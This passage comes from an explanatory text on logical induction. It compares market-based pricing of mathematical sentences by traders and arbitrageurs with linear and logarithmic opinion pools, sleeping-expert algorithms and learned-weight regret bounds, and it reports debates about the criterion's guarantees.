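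Other traders express an opinion about only a narrow class of sentences. One of the paper's proofs uses a trader that bets on a single sequence, such as "the nth digit of π is a 7" for each n. On day n, it buys shares of the nth sentence if the price is below 9 cents, and buys at its highest rate below 8. It never holds more than one unsettled share in total. If about a tenth of the shares it buys pay out, it gains at least a cent per share on average. It places no order when the price is above 9 cents, even at 90, and it never trades on sentences outside the sequence, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

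A trader with no idea how likely a sentence is places no order, so it doesn't change the price. A member of a pool can't abstain in this way. If a third member joins the optimist (0.9) and the pessimist (0.4) and reports 0.5 because it has no idea, the equally weighted linear pool drops from 0.65 to 0.60.

### When a probability can be read off a trader

A trader's demand curve for a sentence shows how its order changes with that sentence's price when everything else is held fixed. If the trader buys at every price below some number q and sells at every price above it, then q is the only price at which it doesn't trade, and it is natural to call q its probability for the sentence. All the bettors in the section on pooling rules have demand curves of this shape, but the rules for traders allow many other shapes.

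| Order for X at price p | What the trader does | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 − p | buys below 90 cents, sells above | 0.9 |
| (0.2 − p)(0.5 − p)(0.8 − p) | buys below 20 cents, sells from 20 to 50, buys from 50 to 80, sells above 80 | none |
| 1 | buys a share at any price | none |
| r − p, where r is the price of "not not X" | buys below r, sells above | none |
| 0 | nothing | none |

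The second trader might represent someone who treats the price as information. At 60 cents it behaves as if X were more than 60% likely, and at 40 cents as if X were less than 40% likely. It doesn't trade at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. One could rule out 0.5 as its probability for X, since its trades push the price away from 0.5 on both sides, but there is no reason to choose 0.2 over 0.8. If this trader were alone in the market, all three prices would be fixed points, and MarketMaker could return any of them.

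The third trader buys a share of every sentence every day. Its curve for X matches that of someone certain of X, but its curve for "not X" is the same, and nobody can coherently be certain of both. The fourth trader's crossing point for X on any given day is the price of "not not X". If that price is 60 cents, the trader acts as if X had a probability of 0.6, and if it falls to 30 cents, as if X had a probability of 0.3. Its fixed opinion is that the two sentences are equally likely, and infinitely many probability distributions agree with that.

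Some curves are consistent with a range of probabilities. A trader that buys below 9 cents, sells above 11 and does nothing in between could have any probability from 0.09 to 0.11. The trader that bets on digits of π only buys, so its orders imply only that its probability for a 7 is at least 0.09. The swing trader's curve also depends on what it holds. With no shares it only buys, at 30 cents, and with a full share it only sells, at 70 cents. Its curve can therefore change from one day to the next without any new information about the sentence.

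A probability distribution doesn't determine a trader either. A belief of 0.9 fits the simple trader, the Kelly bettor, the exponential trader and any other trader that buys below 90 cents and sells above. The price for beliefs of 0.9 and 0.4 ranged from 0.5 to 0.71, depending on which of these traders was used. With several sentences, the distribution also doesn't determine which ones its owner will bet on. Someone who gives X a probability of 0.8 must give "not X" 0.2, but may trade only shares of X, in which case other traders set the price of "not X".

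### A market in X and not-X

Suppose two traders have each specialised in this way. Let p be the price of X and r the price of not-X. The first trader orders 0.8 − p shares of X only, and the second orders 0.5 − r shares of not-X only. With nobody else in the market, X costs 80 cents and not-X costs 50 cents. The two prices add to $1.30, although exactly one of the sentences is true.

Now add an arbitrageur that orders s(1 − p − r) shares of each, where s sets the scale of its betting. When the prices add up to more than a dollar, this order is negative, so it sells both. Both net demands are zero when

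0.8 − p + s(1 − p − r) = 0 and 0.5 − r + s(1 − p − r) = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives p − r = 0.3. Adding them gives p + r = 1 + 0.3 ÷ (1 + 2s). The solution is

p = 0.8 − 0.3s ÷ (1 + 2s) and r = 0.5 − 0.3s ÷ (1 + 2s),

and this is the only fixed point.

| Arbitrageur's scale s | Price of X | Price of not-X | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (absent) | 0.800 | 0.500 | 1.300 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 1.100 |
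| 10 | 0.657 | 0.357 | 1.014 |
| 100 | 0.651 | 0.351 | 1.001 |
| towards infinity | 0.650 | 0.350 | 1.000 |

At s = 1, the first trader buys a tenth of a share of X for 7 cents and the second buys a tenth of a share of not-X for 4 cents. The arbitrageur sells to both. It receives 11 cents and must pay out exactly 10, so it earns a cent whether or not X is true. In general it earns s(1 − p − r)² dollars, which is never negative. Budgeter therefore never trims the arbitrageur's orders, so the arbitrageur can double s every day. Its influence can eventually outgrow that of any trader whose orders stay the same size.

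If one trader bets only on X, giving it probability 0.8, and another bets only on not-X, giving it 0.5, the market can settle at 0.65 for X and 0.35 for not-X. Each price then differs from the only direct opinion about that sentence. If the second trader had given not-X a probability of 0.2, the two probabilities would have summed to 1 and X would have stayed at 0.8. So the price of X also depends on a belief about a different sentence.

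A defender of eventwise pooling could reply that not-X isn't a separate sentence, because someone who gives not-X 0.5 should also give X 0.5. If we credit the second trader with that belief, every price of X in the table lies between the two opinions. The price is then a linear pool, with weights of (1 + s) ÷ (1 + 2s) on the first trader and s ÷ (1 + 2s) on the second, or 2/3 and 1/3 at s = 1. But a linear pool uses the same weights for every sentence, and here the weights are swapped for the price of not-X, which is why the two prices don't add up to a dollar. The weights become equal only in the limit as s grows, where the price of X approaches the average of 0.8 and 0.5.

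The reply fails altogether when there are three possible answers. Suppose the deductive process has published that φ and ψ are not both true, so the possible answers are φ, ψ and neither. One trader bets only on φ and another only on ψ, and each gives its sentence a probability of 0.3. A third bets only on "φ or ψ" and gives it 0.9. As before, each orders one share per dollar of disagreement with the price. For each dollar by which the price of "φ or ψ" exceeds the combined price of φ and ψ, an arbitrageur buys s shares each of φ and ψ and sells s shares of "φ or ψ". At s = 1, φ and ψ cost 37.5 cents each and "φ or ψ" costs 82.5. As s grows, the prices tend to 40, 40 and 80 cents.

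φ costs more than the only opinion about it would justify, because someone is confident in "φ or ψ". That person may have no view about how the 0.9 divides between φ and ψ, so we can't credit them with an implicit opinion about φ. If they had given "φ or ψ" a probability of 0.6 instead, φ would have cost 30 cents.

Markets of this kind are therefore not eventwise, and they can move a sentence's price away from a probability that everyone with a view on the sentence shares. The theorem that singles out the linear pools assumes that the pooling rule is eventwise, that it keeps such agreements, and that every member has a full distribution. None of these assumptions holds here, so the theorem gives no reason to expect linear prices from LIA. It doesn't rule them out either, and Kelly bettors on a single question still set a linear price.

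The prices converge to the coherent prices closest to the traders' beliefs, measured by the sum of squared differences. For beliefs of 0.8 and 0.5, these are 0.65 and 0.35, the closest pair that adds up to 1. This measure of distance applies when traders order one share per dollar of disagreement, and other ordering rules would lead to a different one.

### Forecasters who sometimes sleep

Learning theorists, following work by Avrim Blum, have studied members that make forecasts only some of the time. Freund, Schapire and colleagues call them specialists in *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (1997). A specialist is called awake when it makes a forecast and asleep otherwise. They motivate the idea with the task of sorting news articles into categories such as politics or sport, for which Cohen and Singer had already used one of the paper's algorithms. Each of perhaps 100,000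 words in the vocabulary can have a specialist that forecasts only when that word appears in the article. Most specialists are therefore asleep for any given article, which also saves a lot of computing.

Their simplest algorithm, SBayes, keeps a weight for every specialist. On each question it does three things:

1. It forecasts the weighted average of the awake specialists' probabilities, after rescaling their weights to sum to 1.
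2. When the answer arrives, it multiplies each awake specialist's weight by that specialist's probability for the answer, divided by the combined forecast's probability for it.
3. It leaves the weights of the sleeping specialists alone.

Suppose the optimist, the pessimist and a third specialist, who is asleep, each have a weight of 1/3. The forecast is 0.65, since the average leaves out the sleeping specialist. If the sentence is true, the optimist's weight rises to 0.46, the pessimist's falls to 0.21 and the third specialist's stays at 0.33. On the next question the pessimist is asleep, the optimist assigns 0.9 and the third specialist is awake and assigns 0.2. The forecast is then (0.46 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.2) ÷ (0.46 + 0.33), or about 0.61.

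These weights equal the wealth shares in a Kelly market where the third bettor doesn't bet its dollar on the first question. *Sleeping Experts*, a set of lecture slides from Royal Holloway, University of London, gives another way to see this, by assigning the sleeping expert the combined forecast of the awake ones. That forecast doesn't change the average, and the Bayesian update multiplies the sleeper's weight by 1. In the market, a bettor who stays out has the same effect as one whose probability equals the price.

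Freund and colleagues compare SBayes with the best fixed mixture of specialists rather than the best single specialist, because there may be no specialist who is awake for every question. If the same fraction U of the mixture's weight is awake on every question, the algorithm's total log penalty exceeds the mixture's average penalty by at most the KL divergence of the mixture from the starting weights, divided by U. The guarantee is therefore weaker when the specialists in the mixture are awake less often. The theorem also implies that SBayes falls behind any single specialist by at most ln(1 ÷ w) on the questions for which that specialist is awake, where w is the specialist's starting weight. This is the Kelly market's bound from earlier, restricted to those questions.

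A trader that bets only on digits of π can be modeled as a specialist if it has a definite probability for each digit, but an arbitrageur can't. An awake specialist has to give a probability before the algorithm produces the combined forecast, while a trader's order can depend on all of today's prices at once. This lets a trader with no view about X correct the prices of X and not-X.

### The rule that all even bits are 0

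In a forum discussion about logical induction, one participant claimed that a Bayesian mixture of computable predictors would pick up any computable regularity in a sequence of bits. When asked for a proof, the participant withdrew the claim and offered a counterexample, which is a small example of what complete forecasters can miss.

The mixture contains two complete hypotheses, each with probability 1/2. Under hypothesis A, every even-numbered bit is 0 and fair coin tosses decide the odd ones. Under hypothesis B, every odd-numbered bit is 0 and fair coin tosses decide the even ones. The actual sequence is all 0s, so it obeys the rule "all even bits are 0", and one would expect a reasoner to become sure of that rule.

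The rule has the same probability as A, since infinitely many coin tosses under B would almost surely produce a 1 in some even place. The first bit is 0, to which B gave probability 1 and A gave 1/2, so A's probability falls to 1/3. The second bit is also 0, to which A gave probability 1 and B gave 1/2, so A's probability returns to 1/2. It keeps alternating between 1/3 and 1/2 as the 0s continue. Even after a million 0s, the mixture gives the next even bit a probability of only 2/3 of being 0.

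A trader that knows the rule for even bits can buy one share of "this bit is 0" before each of them. It pays 67 cents and receives a dollar every time, so its profit grows without limit while it risks almost nothing. No logical inductor can keep offering that price. If A, B and the new trader are Kelly bettors who start with a dollar each, and the new trader bets only on even bits, its bets raise the price of a share to 78 cents for the first even bit, 91 for the fifth and 98 for the tenth. The price for odd bits stays at 75 cents, and another trader with a rule for those bits would have to join to correct it.

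The specialists' theorem limits the price's total log penalty on the even bits to ln 3, or about 1.10, because the new trader starts with a third of the money and is never wrong on those bits. The mixture of A and B incurs a penalty of 0.41 on every even bit, so its total grows without limit.

The mixture fails only because neither of its hypotheses describes the real sequence, so one can also repair it by adding a third complete hypothesis, that every bit is 0. This hypothesis would soon have nearly all the probability. Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which mixes all computable predictors and favours simple ones, already contains it. The participant expected the method to learn computable rules even in harder cases, but couldn't find a proof. According to another participant, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that a version of the method learns to predict bits that follow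 a deterministic rule. This second participant knew of no proof that it gives two future bits the same probability when a computable rule makes them equal, which is a kind of relation an arbitrageur can enforce directly.

The discussion also produced a harder case, in which every even bit is 1 and no computer program can generate the odd ones. Suppose that one hypothesis somehow predicts every odd bit correctly, while its rival predicts every even bit correctly and gives each odd bit a 50% chance of being 1. Each odd bit doubles the first hypothesis's probability relative to the rival's. Once it is far ahead, the first hypothesis can assign a 90% chance to the next even bit being 0. The bit is 1, so its relative probability falls by a factor of ten, but the next four odd bits raise it by a factor of sixteen. This can repeat forever, and the mixture will keep following the first hypothesis's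 wrong predictions. In a market, a trader that bets only on even bits would pay around 10 cents for a share worth a dollar if the bit is 1, and would collect the dollar each time.

The first participant objected that this was a complaint about Bayesian reasoning in general, and that any good method ought to be at least approximately Bayesian. The reply was that the complaint applies to Bayes only when the prior assigns probability 0 to the real world. This is the normal situation in mathematics, since no trader on LIA's list can predict all of it correctly. The market lets a trader earn money on the part it predicts well without having to be right about the rest.

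### Whether traders are hypotheses

In that discussion, the defender of logical induction called traders "hypotheses" throughout. Abram Demski's *Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* starts from the Bayesian account of how people can reach better beliefs and its gaps, which mainly concern logical uncertainty and reflective consistency (roughly, whether a reasoner can endorse its own way of reasoning). Demski thinks logical induction should change how Bayesians think about hypotheses, and he treats traders as a broader kind of hypothesis.

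One of his reasons is that a market removes the sharp line between a prediction and the evidence that tests it. Someone who buys a share at 30 cents is in effect predicting that its price will rise. A later sale at 50 cents confirms the prediction, and that price is itself a prediction that later trades will test. Even a proof can be treated as a trader, one with unlimited money that always buys the sentence at any price below a dollar. Traders who try to foresee prices for profit behave like hypotheses, and traders who spend money to hold a price at the value they think is correct behave like evidence. Many are in between, such as a trader who buys sentences because they are short and simple. He uses the word "judgement" for all of them, but he still counts some as more hypothesis-like than others.

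Richard Ngo, in *Towards a Formal Scientific Epistemology*, sees traders as a good model of scientific theories but finds it misleading to call them hypotheses. Unlike Bayesian hypotheses, traders don't have probabilities, which he considers a more fundamental change than any that Demski lists. He also points out that bets needn't come from predictions. A trader may bet on the price difference when "A or B" is cheaper than A, much as people often act on reflex without any explicit belief about what will happen. Scientific theories do make predictions, but there is no standard way to turn those predictions into bets.

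Ngo nevertheless expects the largest winnings, at least in science, to go to traders whose models contain insights that others lack. He would like a proof that almost all the wealth ends up with traders who use one particular strategy, such as Kelly betting. With such a proof, one could infer a rich trader's beliefs from its bets. He also notes that scientists can patch a theory that has one wrong belief, and the new version keeps most of the credit the old one earned. In LIA, the patched version is a separate trader that doesn't inherit the original's wealth. To fix this, he suggests letting traders give money to one another or invest in one another.

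The dispute is partly about whether to call traders hypotheses. The word is harmless in a Kelly market where every bettor has a full distribution, because each bettor's share of the wealth equals the probability a Bayesian would give it, and the Bayesian mixture becomes a special case of a market. Ngo's objection is strongest for traders that hold no distribution. LIA gives every trader a starting multiplier that looks like a prior probability, but probabilities over hypotheses have to sum to 1 because only one hypothesis can be right. The rule that φ and "not not φ" are worth the same and the rule that X and not-X are together worth a dollar are both true, so each should have probability 1, and their probabilities would sum to more than 1.

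Wealth doesn't help either, because an arbitrageur earns less as it brings prices closer to consistency. In the market for X and not-X, it makes a cent at s = 1, when the two prices still add up to $1.10, and about a fifth of a cent at s = 10, when they add up to nearly $1.

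## What each method guarantees

A logical inductor's guarantees all follow from its definition, the logical induction criterion, which rules out prices that a trader can exploit. If the prices had a permanent fault that a fast program could detect, a trader could exploit them. A pool's guarantees come from its formula or from the procedure that sets its weights.

### What follows from the criterion

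Each proof assumes that a fault persists and then describes a trader that would exploit it.

**Convergence.** The price of every sentence converges to a limit. Otherwise it would move back and forth across some fixed gap infinitely often, and the trader described earlier, which bets on price swings, would profit each time without ever holding more than one share.

**Coherence in the limit.** The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. By a 1964 theorem of Haim Gaifman, it is enough to check that the prices of theorems tend to 1, that the prices of refutable sentences tend to 0, and that the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of the limiting prices of φ and ψ when the two can't both be true. Suppose a theorem's price settled at 97 cents. A trader could wait until the price had nearly settled and the proof had come out, then buy one share a day and gain about 3 cents on each. The length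 of the wait is a fixed number in the trader's program. Nobody has to know that number, because the proof needs only that such a trader exists, so the theorem gives no date by which prices will be close to coherent.

**Theorems before their proofs.** Converging to 1 on every theorem is a weak requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a method could meet it by giving every sentence 0 and switching to 1 when a proof appears. A logical inductor does better on any sequence of theorems whose nth member a program can write down in time polynomial in n. Its price for the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are.

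"Logical Induction" gives the example of a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, and running the program proves it for any particular n, though this may take far longer than n days. If the price of the nth sentence fell below 1 − ε infinitely often, for some fixed ε, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, make at least ε and buy again, never risking more than a dollar. The paper compares this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

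The same holds for relations between sentences. It may be unpredictable which of "the output on input n is 0", "it is 1" and "it is 2" is true, but their prices on day n add up to nearly a dollar once n is large. Otherwise a trader could keep making money by buying or selling one share of each.

**Frequencies.** A sequence of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if, in the long run, a fraction p of them is true, both overall and within every infinite subsequence that a polynomial-time rule can select using the market's prices. A logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n then tends to p. For example, if late digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents.

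This proof uses the earlier trader that buys these shares below 9 cents and never holds more than one unsettled share. The trader has to find out which of its old bets are settled, but checking everything the deductive process has published could take too long. On day n it therefore runs each check for at most n steps and treats a share as unsettled until a check finishes. This can delay its next bet but never makes it overspend.

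**Unbiasedness.** Suppose a polynomial-time rule uses the market's prices to select infinitely many sentences from an easily generated sequence of decidable sentences. The difference between the average price of the sentences selected so far and the fraction of them that are true comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0. For example, if the rule selects sentences priced near 80 cents, about 80% of them are true in the long run, provided that this fraction converges.

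The difference between the average price of the selected sentences and the proportion that are true may not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues consider sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each block are either all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that nobody can calculate in time, so 50 cents is a reasonable price for each. But after a true block of a million, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and if the next block is false, the figure drops below 10%. If the answer for each selected sentence arrives before the market has to price the next one, the difference always tends to 0.

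The proof uses a family of traders. Suppose that from some day on, the average price stayed at least 2ε below the fraction of true sentences. For each later day k, one trader starts on day k and buys ε/(k + 1) of a share of each selected sentence until it has bought one share in total. Its purchases are so small that missing the days before k changes its profit by at most ε, so it still gains at least ε. A lemma in the paper shows that traders who start later and later can't keep earning such returns against a logical inductor.

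**No expected net update.** As n grows, a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches its expectation that day of the sentence's price on a given later day. If the expected price next month is 80 cents, today's price should already be about 80 cents.

The paper derives this from a more general theorem about expectations, but an example with a trader shows why it holds. Suppose φ costs 60 cents today. A bundle contains a hundredth of a share in each of the sentences "φ will cost more than 0 cents on day 100", "more than 1 cent", and so on up to "more than 99 cents". The bundle pays φ's price on day 100, rounded up to a whole cent, so its cost today is the market's expected price for φ on that day. If the bundle costs 80 cents, the trader can sell it and buy φ, which leaves 20 cents. On day 100, the trader sells φ for what it owes on the bundle, to within a cent.

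**Open-mindedness.** If the axioms can't refute a sentence, its limiting price is above 0. If the price tended to 0, a trader could buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25, another below 12.5 and so on. It would spend less than a dollar in total and own an unlimited number of shares, each worth a dollar in some world that always stays plausible. In a logarithmic pool, by contrast, one member who always gives a sentence probability 0 keeps the pool's probability at 0.

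### Errors that a fixed pool repeats

A pool with fixed weights has no counterpart to these guarantees, because its formula doesn't use past answers. On a yes/no question, linear and logarithmic pools both give a probability between the members' lowest and highest. If every member gives each theorem in some sequence a probability of 0.6 or less, so does the pool, no matter how many of the theorems mathematicians have since proved.

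A pool can be badly biased even when every member is *calibrated*, meaning that 80% of the sentences it gives a probability of 0.8 are true, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose half of the sentences in a sequence are true. Two forecasters each have a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, and their tests make errors independently. Each forecasts 0.8 when its test returns "true" and 0.2 when it returns "false", so both are calibrated.

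Both tests together return "true" for 64% of the true sentences and 4% of the false ones, so when both forecasters say 0.8, the sentence is true about 94% of the time. The linear and logarithmic pools both give 0.8, whatever the weights, because both satisfy unanimity on a yes/no question. If the market also priced these sentences at 80 cents, a trader who could run both tests would gain 14 cents per share on average by buying them. If the answers arrive promptly, the average price of these sentences in a logical inductor has to approach 94 cents.

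Multiplying the forecasters' odds gives the right answer here, since 4 × 4 is odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94. This is a logarithmic pool in which each weight is 1, instead of the weights summing to 1. But if the two forecasters had run the same test, 0.8 would have been right and 0.94 wrong. The correct formula depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, which can be inferred from past answers but not from their probabilities for a single sentence.

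### Pools with learned weights

The weights in a pool needn't be fixed. The Kelly market is a linear pool whose weights change with the bettors' profits, and its total log penalty never exceeds that of any one bettor by more than a constant. Vovk and Watkins showed in 1998 that one can also learn a linear pool's weights so that its total log penalty exceeds that of the best fixed mixture of its members by an amount that grows only logarithmically with the number of questions.

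Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, study the same problem for the logarithmic pool and believe they are the first to do so. On each of T questions, an algorithm chooses the experts' weights. The m experts then give probabilities for n possible answers, and the algorithm receives the log penalty of the pooled forecast. Its *regret* is its total penalty minus the total for the best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight.

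The algorithm has to choose its weights before it receives the forecasts. Otherwise, it could produce almost any result between the forecasts. With forecasts of 90% and 50%, for example, it could choose logarithmic weights that give 70%, the same result as an equal-weight linear pool, and it would no longer be learning weights for a logarithmic pool.

Without further assumptions, no algorithm for choosing a logarithmic pool's weights can guarantee small regret. Suppose there are 100 questions and two experts, and the algorithm starts by giving the first expert a weight of at least 1/2. An adversary can make that expert give the true answer a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ while the other expert gives it 1/2. The pool then gives the true answer a probability of at most about e⁻⁵⁰, for a penalty of at least 50. The second expert's penalty is only 0.69, and if that expert is perfect on the remaining 99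 questions, the algorithm cannot make up the difference. With more questions, the adversary can make the first error proportionally larger. A linear pool with equal weights would still give the true answer a probability of about 1/4, because the second expert gave it 1/2.

Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume that the experts are calibrated, so when an expert gives an answer a probability of 0.1%, that answer must have a 0.1% chance of being correct given the forecast. The adversary still knows the weights and can decide how the experts' forecasts are related, but calibration makes enormous penalties rare enough to control.

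Their algorithm starts with equal weights. After each question it moves the weights a little in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, with steps of roughly 1 ÷ (√T ln T). They prove that its expected regret is at most a constant times

m^((3−α)/2) × n × √T × ln T,

where α is a setting that can take any value between 0 and 1/2. The average regret per question therefore shrinks towards zero. If one ignores the constant and the factors for m and n, it is 0.09 after 10,000 questions and 0.014 after a million. The result survives if the experts are only roughly calibrated, as long as none of them understates the probability of an answer by more than a constant factor. They also show that algorithms of this type with a constant step size can't achieve a rate better than √T.

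This guarantee compares the pool only with other logarithmic pools. In the example with two tests, any weights that sum to 1 give 0.8 when both forecasters say 0.8, so an algorithm can have no regret on those questions and still be 14 percentage points too low every time. Neyman and Roughgarden assume that the experts are calibrated, whereas a logical inductor's prices provably satisfy a form of calibration.

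### Betting on a pool's forecasts

A market can also compete directly with a pool, because a trader can use the pool's output as its belief. The argument below isn't in the 2016 paper, but it relies only on the definitions and the Kelly bettor from earlier sections.

We consider any pool whose members' probabilities and weights a program can compute in polynomial time. The weights may be learned, and the members may use the market's past prices. If the pool is logarithmic, the program rounds the result to a rational number. We assume that the pool gives one sentence a day a probability strictly between 0 and 1. We also assume that, before the next day's trading, the deductive process settles that sentence and the trader can work out the answer.

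Suppose a Kelly bettor starts with a dollar and uses the pool's probabilities as its beliefs. Each answer multiplies its wealth by the pool's probability for that answer divided by the market's. If L is the market's total log penalty and K is the pool's, the bettor's wealth is e^(L − K). The bettor can't lose more than its dollar, so it would exploit the market if L − K, and therefore its wealth, had no upper limit.

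So for every such pool, L − K has a fixed upper bound. The market may do much better than the pool, but over all time it can fall behind only by a limited total amount. This holds even if the members are not calibrated and the answers are not random.

For LIA one can work out the number. Suppose the bettor is trader k on LIA's list and makes its first bet on day k or later. Its worst loss stays below a dollar, so its multiplier stays at 2^(−k). The combined order of all traders gains less than a dollar in total, and the other traders together lose at most 2 dollars, which means that this bettor's profit times 2^(−k) is less than 3 dollars. Its wealth is therefore always below 1 + 3 × 2^k, and

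L − K < ln(1 + 3 × 2^k).

The right-hand side is about 1.9 for the first trader on the list, 8.0 for the tenth and 70 for the hundredth. In a Kelly market where the bettor started with a fraction 2^(−k) of the money, the limits would be 0.7, 6.9 and 69, so LIA's limits are worse by only about 1. The Kelly order needs a minimum value for its denominator, but the trader can halve this minimum every day, so the formula fails only at prices extremely close to 0 or 1.

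The condition on when bets settle matters. If the nth sentence settles on day 10n, a bettor who stakes most of its money on each bet and waits for the answer can bet on only a few days, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The pool could beat the market on all the days in between without this bettor making any profit.

The sentences in blocks show that the market can then fall behind by any amount. Suppose a pool always gives 0.9 and the market always gives 0.5. After a true block of a million sentences, the pool's total log penalty is at least 400,000 lower than the market's. If the next block is false, the pool's total becomes more than 15 million higher. No fast program could predict at the time of the bets whether a block would be true or false, so a trader following the pool would have to risk ever larger losses.

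The market therefore can't do worse than a pool forever in a way that a trader could exploit with limited risk, but it can do worse for long stretches when the answers come late.

### Averaging two logical inductors

If two distributions are coherent, so is their linear pool. But the average of two logical inductors is not always a logical inductor. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives a counterexample, which answers a question from Sam Eisenstat.

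The counterexample can use the paradoxical sentences from earlier. Let A be any logical inductor, and let the nth sentence be true exactly when A's price for it on day n is below 50 cents. By the Paradox Resistance theorem, A's prices for these sentences tend to 50 cents. Let B be a market built in the same way as LIA, but which also admits slower traders with enough time to calculate A's prices. B is also a logical inductor, because its traders include all the polynomial-time ones. The slower traders can work out which sentences are true, so B's price tends to a dollar for the true sentences and to zero for the false ones.

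The average of A and B therefore tends to 75 cents when the sentence is true and to 25 cents when it is false. A trader can buy at around 75 cents, sell at around 25, and wait for each bet to settle before making the next. Eventually it gains about 25 cents on each bet, so the average is not a logical inductor.

The same sentences don't work against the logarithmic pool. A's odds tend to 1 to 1 and B's odds on true sentences grow without limit, so the geometric mean of the two also grows without limit. For example, if A is at 50% and B is at 99.99%, the pool is at about 99%. The pool tends to the right answer on these sentences, and the trader's profit per bet shrinks to zero.

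A small change to the sentences, which doesn't appear in the published counterexample, lets a trader exploit the logarithmic pool too. As before, the nth sentence is true when A's price for it is below 50 cents, but this is now reversed whenever a certain digit of π is 0 or 1. The digits are so far along in π that traders in both markets can't predict them. A's price still tends to 50 cents, because at any lower price 80% of the sentences would be true and traders would buy. B's traders can calculate A's price but not the digit, so B's price tends to 80 or 20 cents. The geometric mean of odds of 1 and 4 is 2, so the logarithmic pool tends to 67 cents for sentences that are true 80% of the time. A trader who buys them gains 13 cents per share on average. The linear pool does slightly worse, at 65 cents.

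Both examples depend on B's traders having much more computing time than A's. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* leaves open whether averaging would work for two markets whose traders can see each other's prices. In the discussion below it, a commenter added that a weighted average of two logical inductors' limits isn't always the limit of a logical inductor either. There are uncountably many possible weights but only countably many computable markets, so some weighted averages aren't the limit of any computable market. The commenters don't seem to have settled whether every average with computable weights is the limit of a logical inductor.

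### Guarantees that hold from the first day

Pools have several advantages over the market. A linear pool of coherent members is coherent on every question, while LIA guarantees coherent prices only in the limit. Both pools satisfy unanimity on a yes/no question, but a market may not. Pooling a thousand forecasts takes a few thousand arithmetic operations, whereas MarketMaker's brute-force search is far too slow to use. The regret bounds for learned weights hold after any number of questions, and one can calculate them in advance, at least up to a constant.

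Some of this advantage disappears for mathematics, where a fully coherent member would already know every theorem. Pooling takes little computation, but that doesn't include the computation needed to produce the members' forecasts.

LIA's convergence is slow for a reason that no improvement to the algorithm can remove. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can say, for every theorem, how long one must wait until its price stays above, say, 99 cents. Suppose there were a computable function that gave the waiting time for any theorem and any level of confidence. Then one could decide whether an arbitrary sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

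- The first looks for a proof. If the sentence is a theorem, this search eventually succeeds.
- The second looks for a day after the waiting time for some level of confidence on which the price is still below that level. If the sentence isn't a theorem, its limiting price is below a dollar, so this search eventually succeeds.

Exactly one of the searches would succeed and settle the question. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of a consistent theory that can describe computer programs, as the theories used for mathematics can. The result applies to every logical inductor over such a theory.

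### Results that say "eventually"

Nearly all the theorems about logical inductors show that a pattern will hold eventually, but not when. In an online discussion of the 2016 paper, one critic argued that this makes the criterion too weak to identify good methods. The criterion limits a trader's profits, but not how long the market can take to correct the fault that the trader is betting on. At any given time, LIA includes only finitely many traders, so the trader that bets on a given pattern may not have joined yet.

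The critic compared this with finding the zero of a function. Newton's method and a search through all the fractions in an arbitrary order both provably converge, but only Newton's method is useful. Similarly, if LIA stopped adding traders after some enormous number of days, all its theorems would fail, even though no one alive today would live to see a different price.

A defender replied that much of theoretical computer science consists of results like these, and that some delay is unavoidable. In Bayesian inference, too, the time needed to learn something depends on the prior probability of the correct hypothesis. If two hypotheses differ only in what they predict for the distant future, nobody can tell them apart before then. The defender also claimed that keeping track of the finite amounts in the proof would give a bound on the total number of mistakes such a market makes, as in ordinary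 learning theory.

The limit on L − K above is a bound of this type. Suppose a Kelly bettor is almost certain of every sentence in some sequence of theorems, is tenth on LIA's list, and always gets its answers by the next day. Each time LIA prices a theorem at 90 cents or less, the bettor's wealth grows by at least a factor of 1.11. Its wealth has to stay below 3,073 dollars, so this can happen on at most 76 days after it joins. A trader that instead buys only one share each time could gain as little as 10 cents per share, so LIA could make the same mistake about 30,000 times before that trader reached the limit.

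The critic's objection still matters, because the bound doesn't limit when the 76 mistakes can occur. If each answer took ten times as many days to arrive as the previous one, and the bettor waited for each answer before betting again, its 76th bet would fall on about day 10⁷⁵. The market could misprice all the theorems between those bets without adding to the count.

The position on the list is a bigger problem. If the list orders programs by length, a 1,000-bit program is at around position 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the limit on L − K is about 0.69 × 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The defender suggested weighting traders by 2^(−length) instead, since simpler patterns are more likely to be useful. With suitably encoded programs, the same argument then gives a limit of about 694, which allows roughly 6,600 of these mistakes. But if one trader joined per day, the trader would still join only after about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ days. Admitting more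 traders each day would shorten the wait but lengthen each day's calculation.

The critic agreed that results for a particularly good ordering would be interesting. The disagreement was partly about the criterion's purpose. The critic wanted it to pick out methods that work in practice, while the defender saw it as a proof that certain goals are achievable at all.

### The cost of finding prices

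Even with few traders, finding the prices may be hard. Bayesian inference with a modest number of fast hypotheses is fast, since each observation requires one multiplication per hypothesis and a rescaling. Setting prices in a market with equally few fast traders requires finding a fixed point. Finding Brouwer fixed points is in a class of problems called PPAD, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for the hardest problems in that class. A researcher who generalised the method beyond logic has said that the method therefore seems computationally intractable even for a modest number of traders.

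The same researcher noticed that the problem becomes much easier when each trader's order always points straight down the slope of its own bowl-shaped (convex) function of the prices. The combined order then points down the slope of the sum of these functions, which is also bowl-shaped. The market's prices are at the bottom of that bowl, and finding the bottom is a standard problem with fast algorithms.

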